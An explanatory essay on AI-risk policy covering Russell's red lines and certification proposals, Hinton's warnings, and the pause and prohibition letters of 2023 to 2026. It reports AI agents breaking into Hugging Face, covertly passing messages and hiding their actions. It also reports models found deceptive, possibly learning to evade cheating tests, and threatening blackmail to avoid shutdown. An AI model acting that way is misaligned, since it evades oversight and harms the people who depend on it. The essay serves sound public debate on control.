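In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell considered a ban on research into general-purpose AI and thought it neither likely nor practical. He argued that human-level AI was too valuable economically, and that progress came largely from mathematics on whiteboards, where nobody could know in advance which equations to forbid. But he rejected the claim that research is impossible to control, because biologists had restricted their own work on genetic engineering. The whiteboard argument has weakened since then, as frontier models now need tens of thousands of specialized chips, which are much easier to detect than mathematical work.

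In March 2023 Russell signed the Future of Life Institute's letter. He told the World Economic Forum's podcast that he wanted a pause in developing and releasing more powerful models while regulation caught up, because governments move slowly and the technology was moving fast. He said people had misread the letter as calling for a ban on AI research.

Later that year he put more emphasis on "red lines", things no AI system may do. The examples in his July 2023 testimony to the US Senate included a system copying itself without permission and breaking into other computers. In September he explained the appeal of such rules to Fortune (2023): "It puts the existential risk on the company." Unlike a six-month pause, a red line has no end date. A developer has to wait until it can show compliance, and may lose its business if it breaks the rule.

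Russell also supported the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which in September 2025 urged governments to reach an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026. At its launch he was asked, in effect, how companies could comply with rules they did not know how to meet. He answered that they could do so by "not building AGI until they know how to make it safe", as *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* reports. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks.)

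A month later he signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it could be done safely. He described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The signatories did not want to stop AI research as a whole, and developers could end the prohibition by meeting its conditions. But a rule that stops everyone until they meet a condition is still a moratorium, and it could last a very long time if nobody knows how to meet that condition.

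In February 2026 Russell thought AGI was still several major breakthroughs away, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, so he did not base this demand on a belief that human-level AI was about to arrive. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quoted him the same month as saying that governments were committing "a total dereliction of duty" by letting private companies gamble with everyone's life. He believed the heads of the main AI companies wanted to disarm but could not do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them.

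Russell told NDTV that one chief executive considered a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl the best case, because it would make governments regulate. He did not name the executive, so nobody can check the remark. Several company heads have said in public that they would stop or slow down if others did, which is better evidence that competition keeps them from doing so.

By mid-2026 Russell sounded more alarmed. In the interview that Gardels reports, he distinguished the moment when people lose control of AI from an earlier one, when less time remains before that loss than is needed to solve the control problem. He said most of the people he talked to thought the earlier moment had already passed. According to the article's headline, AI has entered the loss-of-control transition itself, which is a stronger claim than Russell makes in the quotes.

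Russell nevertheless criticized the most prominent proposal to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a letter called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He compared his plan to the safety car in Formula One racing, which makes every driver slow down without ending the race. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026) reports Russell's reply that safety requirements cannot depend on how much time a slowdown provides. A new aircraft enters service only after it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. Russell said Amodei's approach was as if Boeing released a new plane every year and hoped to finish testing in time.

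Russell and Amodei disagree less than the metaphors suggest. Amodei also wrote that a model reaching a given level of capability should need certificates showing that it meets safety criteria, and Russell recognized this as his own idea of red lines. They differ on what should happen when the tests are unfinished. Pacing reduces the number of models that reach the market before anyone has shown them to be safe, whereas Russell's rule would allow none.

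### Aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants

Russell told readers in September that the chance of losing control of superintelligent systems should be about one in 100 million per year, not the one in ten or one in five that he attributed to some company heads. His figure is less extreme than it looks, because if loss of control killed everyone, that risk would amount to an average of about 80 deaths a year in a world of eight billion people. The executives' estimates usually cover the whole course of AI development, so they are not directly comparable with Russell's yearly figure, but the gap is still very large.

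Nobody could confirm such a low risk from experience alone, because 95 percent confidence would require about 300 million years of operation without a failure, added up over many independent systems. Aviation regulators face the same difficulty. They require a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and no test program lasts that long. Engineers instead combine tests with calculation. They measure how often each part fails and work out which combinations of failures would bring the aircraft down. An AI developer would need a comparable account of how a model produces its behavior, but no one can yet divide a neural network's weights into parts with known failure rates.

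Medicines seem closer to AI, because regulators approve drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. The company compares patients who take the drug with patients who get a placebo or another treatment. A trial with a few thousand participants can reveal common side effects but cannot rule out very rare ones. Regulators tolerate this because a bad drug harms the people who take it and can be withdrawn. Similar trials might work for the everyday harms of chatbots, but an AI model, unlike a drug, might recognize that it is in a trial and behave differently.

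OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows why good test results may not be enough. It scored a perfect zero on the test for cheating that recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had investigated the break-in, told readers he did "not find it encouraging" to see specific kinds of misbehavior fall from a high rate in an earlier model to almost nothing. The score can't show whether a model no longer tends to cheat or has only learned to avoid the particular kinds of cheating its developers look for.

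OpenAI later scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. Russell responded in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, "I think it's about time". The decision shows that tests can reveal enough danger to stop a release. Showing that a model is safe is much harder, because it could pass every test that anyone has thought of and still be unsafe.

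Russell demands less when he compares AI with nuclear power. At the red lines launch, he said that nuclear developers did not build plants until they had some idea how to stop them from exploding. Nuclear engineers had a physical theory of what makes a chain reaction run away, and regulators could use it to set limits. American regulators, for example, aim for serious core damage less than about once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. That is a far looser target than Russell's, but a damaged core does not threaten all of humanity. AI developers have no comparable theory of what makes a model escape control. Even a good theory did not prevent Chernobyl, where the design had serious flaws and the operators broke the rules.

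Certification also depends on who does it. Russell has cited Boeing's 737 Max 8 as a warning to companies that cut corners. According to Stellar Moments' summary of another session, he said Boeing bypassed certification and that two crashes then killed 346 people and cost about $80 billion. The US regulator did certify the plane, but it had left much of the assessment to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing misled it about the flight-control software involved in both crashes. This makes the example more worrying for AI, where outside inspectors depend even more on the companies for access and expertise.

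In the same session Russell argued for strict legal liability, noting that a Microsoft license limited the company's liability to $5. Liability would give companies a strong reason to prevent harms they could survive and pay for, but it is a poor deterrent to extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

Developers can currently support narrower claims. The most convincing is that a model is too weak to do a particular kind of damage even if it tries. That claim is harder to support for stronger models, as OpenAI found with Astra in August 2026. Axios reports that the company was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged "various degrees of misalignment" in its unreleased models. Developers can also argue that containment and monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. Such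 arguments may justify using a model under those safeguards, but they do not come close to showing that the risk is as low as one in 100 million.

If governments applied Russell's figure to frontier models today, no developer could meet it, and the rule would stop work on them for an unknown time. Russell accepts this consequence. He wrote in September that humanity has the right to halt a technology that becomes unacceptably dangerous, no matter how much investors have already spent. Governments could choose a less demanding standard, such as evidence that a model will not cross certain red lines under realistic attack. Some models might pass, and the rule would then work more like drug approval than a moratorium. But this standard would leave a much higher risk than Russell considers acceptable.

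Models with published weights pose a further difficulty because a regulator cannot withdraw them from use as it can ground an airliner. Russell warned in November 2026 that within a year they could be powerful enough to pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people, since users can remove the safeguards and ask for help with biological weapons. Daily Baltic reports that he suggested building an unremovable security lock into chips during manufacture. The lock would not affect chips that people already own.

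## Geoffrey Hinton: why he changed his mind and what he asks for

Geoffrey Hinton fears much the same outcome as Russell, but he grew alarmed at how well machines learn, whereas Russell objects to how engineers give them their goals. Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist born in 1947, worked on neural networks for decades before they became fashionable. He helped popularize backpropagation, the algorithm that works out how each weight in a network should change to reduce its errors. In 2012 he and two students at the University of Toronto built a network that recognized objects in photographs far better than its rivals, and Google bought their company the next year. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

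### Why he left Google

The New York Times first reported Hinton's departure on May 1, 2023. He told the paper that he wanted to speak freely about the risks of AI and that part of him regretted his life's work. But he called his employer a "proper steward" of the technology (Fortune, 2023). *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* transcribes the further reasons he gave at a conference two days later. He was 75, he forgot things when he programmed, and he had recently changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with the brain.

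Hinton had long thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Then a chatbot he was testing at Google appeared to understand a joke he told it, and this unsettled him, as Allyn reported in *"The godfather of AI" warns of AI possibly outperforming humans* (2023). GPT-4 also solved a puzzle he had expected it to fail. In the puzzle, a house has white, blue and yellow rooms, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants all the rooms to be white in two years' time. GPT-4 advised painting the blue rooms yellow.

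On May 3, 2023, Hinton predicted, "without much confidence", that smarter-than-human AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, and added that he might be totally wrong. He gave the same range in August 2025, which moved the expected dates about two years later, although Entrepreneur presented it as a shortened forecast.

### Copies that learn together

Hinton said that models like GPT-4 had about a trillion connections, compared with a hundred trillion in a human brain, yet held perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. On those rough figures, a model stores 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection as a brain. He concluded that backpropagation might be a much better learning algorithm than whatever the brain uses.

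That depends on what "better" means. A frontier model trains on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes, while a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that. Backpropagation may be better at storing a lot of knowledge in few connections, and the brain may be better at learning from few examples. But a machine has less need to learn from few examples if it can process enough of them, and digital copies of a model can divide that work.

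Suppose 10,000 identical copies of a model each train on different data. Each copy calculates a change to every weight. The copies then average their changes and all apply the result. If three copies calculate changes of +0.06, +0.03 and −0.03 to a weight of 0.50, the average is +0.02 and all three set the weight to 0.52. They remain identical, and each has learned something from data that only the others processed.

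People cannot do this because no two brains have the same connections. A physicist has to put what she knows about quantum mechanics into sentences, from which a student slowly rebuilds it. Digital copies need a lot of energy and precisely manufactured hardware, but they can outlive any particular machine because the same weights will run on another one. "So we've got immortality, but it's not for us," Hinton told the conference, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

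Hinton went too far in saying that whenever one copy learns anything, all the others know it. If only one copy in 10,000 comes across a fact, averaging the copies' changes shrinks that copy's change to a ten-thousandth of its size. When the errors of 10,000 copies are independent, averaging makes the estimate of the best change about 100 times more precise, because precision grows with the square root of the number of copies. The copies therefore don't learn 10,000 times as fast as one. Companies also normally freeze a model's weights before release, so the copies that serve customers do not pool their experience this way.

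Copies can still cooperate without averaging anything. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together by communicating much as people do. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that six research groups found the agents had passed messages through at least ten other websites.

Hinton's comparison of two doctors still holds despite these objections. One doctor has seen a thousand patients and the other a hundred million, so the second will notice patterns in rare diseases that the first has no chance of seeing. This is true even if all the sharing happens during training. The comparison is a good reason to expect machines that know more than any person, but we can't infer from it what they would try to do.

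### Why a machine would seek control

Evolution gave people goals, such as eating and avoiding pain, that are hard to turn off. Digital systems did not evolve, and Hinton acknowledged in 2023 that if people could choose the machines' goals, "maybe it'll all be okay". But he worried about subgoals, the intermediate aims an agent sets itself in pursuit of the goal it was given. He thought an agent that could create its own subgoals would soon find that more control helps with almost anything. At a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, he named staying alive as another subgoal (Fortune, 2025). The same subgoal leads Russell's coffee robot to disable its off switch.

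Hinton partly agrees with the objection that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to know what people meant. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) recounts a September 2026 interview with the Atlantic in which he imagined asking an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent might decide to get rid of people. A really smart one would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. But it might still protect itself to carry out its mission, and understanding what people want does not make it care about them. Hinton said that at present these systems mainly try "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

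The objection that seeking control has drawbacks as well as uses is harder to answer. An agent that can finish its work in ten minutes gains nothing by seizing a power grid, and its developers can penalize it for trying. The argument therefore applies best to agents with large, open-ended goals. Hinton replies by pointing to what models already do. He told Australian radio that they had threatened to blackmail people who were going to turn them off. In the best-known case, Anthropic designed a test that left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. The result shows that a model can behave this way, but not how often it would. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence because nobody staged it. The agents had instructions to exploit a software flaw, which explains the hacking, but they also hid their actions from the researchers.

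### Can the less intelligent stay in charge?

In May 2023 Hinton told CNN that there were very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. There are more than he suggested. Voters dismiss governments full of people cleverer than they are, and investors hire and fire brilliant scientists. Those arrangements work because the clever people are few, depend on everyone else and are only slightly cleverer. Hinton has a much larger gap in mind, and compared people facing a superintelligence to a two-year-old who is asked whether he wants peas or cauliflower and does not realize that he could refuse both. The machine would have learned manipulation from everything people have written on the subject, including Machiavelli, and if it could persuade people to act for it, it would not need to act directly.

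This is also why Hinton has little confidence in an off switch. In September 2026 a senator tried to rush through a bill to let the government shut down dangerous AI systems, but a single objection blocked it. Hinton told CNN the same week that a kill switch would not work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). Lem's advisory machine presented a similar problem, since people could still switch it off but no longer had a good reason to.

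The few examples all involve creatures that evolved without being designed by the weaker party, whereas people design AI. By August 2025 Hinton was trying to use that difference. He said a baby controlling its mother is the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and he wanted developers to build AI that cares for people as a mother does. He thought trying to keep a superior machine submissive would fail. Futurism reports that he told the conference, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me."

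The proposal uses Hinton's argument about the danger of subgoals to explain how AI could remain safe. A machine tends to protect its goals because it would be less likely to achieve them if they changed. A machine that cares about people should therefore resist any change that would make it stop caring. Hinton said that most AI mothers would not want to lose the maternal instinct, because they would not want us to die.

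TechCentral.ie calls the idea sexist, though not necessarily in intent. That objection applies only to the metaphor, and "parent" would work as well as "mother". The more important problem is how to build such a machine, which Hinton admitted he did not know. Evolution had a very long time to produce parental care, and some parents are still neglectful. A machine that protects its goals would also protect any mistake in them, much like Carey's faulty robot, which ignored the person's instructions.

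The baby's control is also limited, since it can wake its mother at night but can't decide where the family lives. Hinton contrasted mothers with assistants on this point, saying that "you can't fire your mother". He told the Atlantic that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people because that would be the way to get things done. His best outcome would therefore still be a loss of control, with people safe but no longer in charge. He is not confident that people will get it. In U of T News' *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, he added "But maybe not" after suggesting that people might keep such machines benevolent.

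### Why he did not sign the pause letter

Hinton did not sign the Future of Life Institute's letter in March 2023. He was still at Google and did not want to criticize it or other companies in public, according to a New York Times passage quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence*. He still did not support the letter after leaving Google. He told CNN (2023), "I don't think we can stop the progress," arguing that people in China would carry on if people in America stopped, and that it was very hard to verify whether anyone was doing the work. He described the letter as a petition to stop working on AI, although its signatories had asked only for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4.

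Hinton called a pause "utterly unrealistic", as Daniel (2023) reports in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*. He was judging what people would do, and was much more sympathetic to the aim. He told the May conference that for anyone who took the existential risk seriously, it "might be quite sensible to just stop developing these things any further", but then said it was completely naive to think that would happen. The campaign group PauseAI displays the "quite sensible" remark on its website without the one that followed, which makes him look like an early supporter of a halt.

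His requests that spring were inconsistent. He told the New York Times that companies should not scale up their systems further until they understood whether they could control them, which is close to a conditional moratorium. On May 5 he wrote that the possible benefits were so great that development should continue, with comparable resources going into safety. At the end of the month his name came first on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction but proposed no policy.

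### From more safety research to a prohibition

Hinton's warning has changed little since then. In March 2023 he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at "somewhere between 1% and 100%". In September 2026 he put the chance of losing control somewhere well above 1 percent and well below 99, though he has also given a figure of 10 to 20 percent. He now asks considerably more of governments.

His position began to change within months. In October 2023 he, Russell and others published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). They asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Developers of frontier models would have to show that their plans kept the risks within acceptable limits. Governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and,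 in a conditional moratorium, to halt it if worrying capabilities appeared, "until adequate protections are ready".

On October 22, 2025, he signed the statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Under the 2023 plan, work could continue until something worrying happened, whereas the prohibition would apply from the start. According to the text in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), it would end only with broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and with strong public support. The prohibition covers only superintelligence, so Hinton could sign the statement and still want ordinary AI to advance.

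In September 2026, Hinton backed Amodei's call to slow down. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports that he called it sensible and said it would be foolish to build systems that exceed human intelligence until someone has worked out how to control them. On September 16, Senator Bernie Sanders convened a private meeting where Hinton briefed US senators with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to act.

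His later requests were not always for more restraint. He told the Atlantic that a slowdown was better than nothing but not good enough, and that the government needed independent evaluators to test models. He also said that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel and not its brakes, even though he had signed a call for a prohibition. On October 6 he repeated that AI development would not stop. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that he wanted developers to prove their models safe before release, as drug companies must.

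Regulation may be enough for ordinary AI, with a moratorium reserved for superintelligence. But requiring approval before release does not address Hinton's own fears very well, because it does not cover training or internal use. The 2023 paper's proposal was better on this point because it would have given outside auditors access from the start of a model's development.

In a Guardian interview published on October 13, Hinton said people were "creating alien beings" and had only a couple of years to adapt. He also answered Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had dismissed his predictions. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the same day Hinton joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack, and to record when containment fails. In early November, TechRadar's *It might be that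 we would have been better off never developing* reported his view that humanity might have been better off without AI, and that governments might not regulate it properly until there was a serious incident.

Later that month Hinton returned to the subject of China, which had been his main reason for rejecting a pause. *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) describes Anthropic as arguing that it should press on in case China develops advanced AI first. Hinton was not convinced. He asked whether it was better to join a company that worries more about safety and hope that it wins, or to "just try and slow everything down anyway". Kennedy took him to clearly prefer slowing down. Hinton can hold this view and still believe that China would ignore an American pause. In 2023 he had suggested that the two countries might agree on how to prevent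 an AI takeover because neither would survive one, just as they share an interest in avoiding nuclear war.

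## The open letters of 2023 to 2026 and what followed

Hinton did not sign the pause letter of March 2023, but he signed three later appeals: the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction (May 2023), the Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) and a letter from scientists about containing AI models that can hack (October 2026). Of the four, only the pause letter and the superintelligence statement proposed a moratorium on development, and even some early signatories of the pause letter did not want one.

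### What the signatories asked for

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) after consulting Russell, the heads of several nonprofits and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called for a public and verifiable pause of at least six months on training models stronger than GPT-4, covering all the key developers. If the developers could not arrange this quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

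The letter leaves open what would happen if the protocols were not ready after six months. Six months was a minimum, and the signatories also wanted developers to build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. Taken literally, that principle would keep a moratorium in place until somebody could justify such confidence, which might take many years. A reader could therefore sign in support of a short pause or of something close to Russell's rule that developers must show safety first. Much of the rest of the letter did not depend on a pause, including the proposals for new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

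The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a statement of a single sentence. Its signatories agreed that the whole world should work to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, as it should with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice their most serious worries and to show how many others shared them. The statement contains no moratorium or other policy, so the head of an AI company could sign it and still approve a larger training run without contradicting himself.

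The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is almost as short, but it does propose a policy, although Russell denied that it was a ban in the usual sense. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In the launch press release, Hardin defined it as AI that outperforms all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. A model could reach the lower threshold years before the higher one, and a government drafting a law would have to choose between them. Because both thresholds are based on capability, a developer would not know in advance which training run to cancel.

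*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) responded in October to AI models' break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere that summer. It asks developers to keep "cyber-capable" models disconnected from the internet by default (airgapping). An international body would set standards for other forms of containment that allow more access. Developers would have to report every security incident involving a containment failure to this body, and the reports would eventually become public. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, said in BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) that the drafters had first talked to people in both AI and computer security.

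Companies could keep training models under these rules, so the letter does not propose a moratorium on development, but it could still have a large effect on deployment. Its recommendation covers organizations that deploy models as well as those that develop them, and the signatories do not define "cyber-capable". If the term includes models already on sale that can find and exploit software flaws, customers could lose online access to them until the new standards were ready. The pause letter did not cover existing products.

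| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Scientists' letter, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity stopped | Training | None | Development | Connecting models to outside networks |
| Threshold | More powerful than GPT-4 | None | Significantly better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | "Cyber-capable", undefined |
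| Duration | At least six months | None | No end date | No end date, but meant as a first step |
| Condition for lifting | None stated for the pause itself | None | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | None stated; new standards would allow other forms of containment |
| Enforcement | Voluntary but verifiable, with a government moratorium as a fallback | None | None named | Voluntary at first, then an international body with no stated penalties |

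According to the Center for AI Safety, the policy analyst Dean Ball and others soon criticized the superintelligence statement for its lack of detail on how to carry out a moratorium, which they said would be difficult. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Within weeks, researchers had worked out some of them in a proposed international agreement that quoted the statement and would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. But Ball's objection still limits what the signatures can prove, because someone who signed a sentence about prohibition has not agreed to data center inspections or a limit on chips, and might reject both.

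### Who signed which

Researchers and technology entrepreneurs dominated the early list for the pause letter. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories a week after the letter's date, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. Some of the first names were false, because people shared the letter on social media before its planned release and malicious users added other people's names. The institute later tightened its checks and now counts 31,810 signatures.

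Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, did not sign the pause letter, but all three signed the extinction statement two months later. So did Bill Gates, who had said in April that a pause would not solve the challenges. They may have thought that the danger was real but a pause would be useless, as Hinton did at the time. The extinction statement was also much easier for a company head to sign because it did not oblige the company to do anything. A smaller group signed both documents, among them Bengio, Russell, Mostaque and Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning.

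The superintelligence statement drew a far wider range of signatories. They included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; the former Irish president Mary Robinson; and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, seven former members of Congress. The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, the actor Stephen Fry and the singer Kate Bush also signed. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed, but the online guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* says that no leader of an AI company had signed by October 2025. That must refer to the leading companies, since Mostaque signed this statement too.

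The number of signatures grew from almost 65,000 in the first weeks to 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition, and the institute later counted 134,015. In March 2026 the institute joined unions, church bodies and family groups in supporting *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose supporters want to keep humans in charge of AI. The unions included the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

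Such a broad coalition makes it hard to dismiss the worry as the view of one political party or one school of computer scientists. It adds little evidence about the danger, because singers and bishops have no special knowledge of whether engineers can control a superintelligent machine. Their support is more relevant to the statement's other condition, that the public must agree.

In July 2026 company leaders signed a letter closer to their own position, which asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organized it. Notebookcheck reported 1,293 signatories within days, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic then backed the letter as companies. Peter Wildeford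 of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party.

Most signatories of the October 2026 letter were again academics, but many of them specialized in computer security. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that they came from 34 countries. The 420 signatories include the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh and Haixin Duan of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than an existential risk from AI. That is a weak reason to reject this letter. Its signatories accept that the incidents can be seen as lapses in ordinary security, and its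 main remedies would be sensible even if LeCun is right.

### Why experts signed the pause letter

In the spring of 2023 Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories what they had meant by signing. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories. The participants came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

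Almost none of these signatories had much hope that laboratories would pause for six months. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed had expected it. Several did not think a pause was the right step. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

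A large majority also did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. They talked more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the growing power of a few companies. (The letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about such present-day harms, whose authors publicly rejected the letter.)

They signed more to reach regulators and developers than to secure the letter's central demand. Every participant thought AI development was moving too fast. Many wanted to alert regulators, and Alan Winfield, a British professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Others hoped to help developers who were trapped in competition. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought companies were unlikely to pause, partly because they did not trust one another to do the same. Peter Reiner of the University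 of British Columbia said the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious".

A few signatories did want to stop. Reiner thought it would be wise to step back and let everyone breathe. James Koppel, who had earned his doctorate at MIT, believed that developing anything more powerful than GPT-4 was unsafe, and that even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to do it. Perilli, who also signed, did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing.

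Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample was very small and biased. Only about a quarter of their emails led to a contribution, and the early signatories, many of whom the institute had approached personally, may differ from the tens of thousands who joined later. Most of the conversations took place a month or more after the letter came out, and no company had agreed to pause by then, so some people may have remembered being more skeptical than they were. Hindsight explains less of Vardi's skepticism, since he objected to the text itself.

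The study therefore cannot show what share of all signatories wanted a pause, but a few clear cases are enough to show that a signature is poor evidence of support for one. The failure to produce a pause also counts less against the letter, since many of those studied had other aims.

### What followed the pause letter

No leading laboratory announced a pause in response. The closest any came was in April 2023, when Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he did not present this as compliance with the letter, outsiders could not check it, and OpenAI kept extending GPT-4. Google said in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and released it in December, claiming that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. So at least one company spent part of those six months on the kind of training the signatories had asked it to stop. Reiner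 suspected that companies might have rushed even more without the letter, but admitted that nobody could know.

The organizers were disappointed with the companies and more pleased with the public. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), director Anthony Aguirre complained that AI companies would not say when or how they might slow down, and said that the "steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now". The institute proposed that governments register large accumulations of compute and require licenses to deploy powerful systems, which would make a later halt easier to order.

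Other signatories differed sharply in their views of the same six months. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said he had supported the letter to make experts' fears known and see how people responded, and he found the results "mindblowing". The psychologist Gary Marcus saw a lot of talk and many photo opportunities but not enough action, and said that no new laws had passed.

By the first anniversary, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, was more critical of the companies. They had not paused and, if anything, had sped up, investing vast sums in infrastructure for larger models. He concluded that safety would have to be imposed from outside, and welcomed three steps by governments. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the US government. Twenty-eight countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. The European Parliament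 had passed the AI Act, the first comprehensive law on the technology.

All three came after the letter, but it is much harder to show that the letter caused any of them. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before the letter. Biden's order resembled the letter's demand for oversight of highly capable systems, but officials had their own reasons to act once ChatGPT had made AI a public issue, and the extinction statement and several congressional hearings came between the letter and the order. It is also hard to show that the letter led the Center for AI and Digital Policy to file a complaint asking the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. The institute says this happened "in the same week", but the timing alone does not establish a connection.

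A few smaller effects are easier to trace because the people involved referred to the letter directly. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, used it to urge its member states to act faster on AI ethics principles they had already adopted. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act responded publicly to the letter. They thought parts of it were alarmist but shared its main concern, and they called for a world summit on AI. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the Parliament. Officials paid attention in each case, as many of the signatories interviewed had hoped, but none of these officials tried to stop a training run.

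It is too early to judge the scientists' letter of October 2026 in the same way. Some events that may look like its successes happened before it was published. Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, had already suggested an international "technology stability board" to regulate the testing and release of models and collect incident reports. Two days before the letter appeared, the Trump administration lifted its block on American AI companies letting Britain's AI Security Institute test their models early. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, which suggests that the signatories would have to persuade the EU that a new body was necessary.

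### Whether the public wants a prohibition

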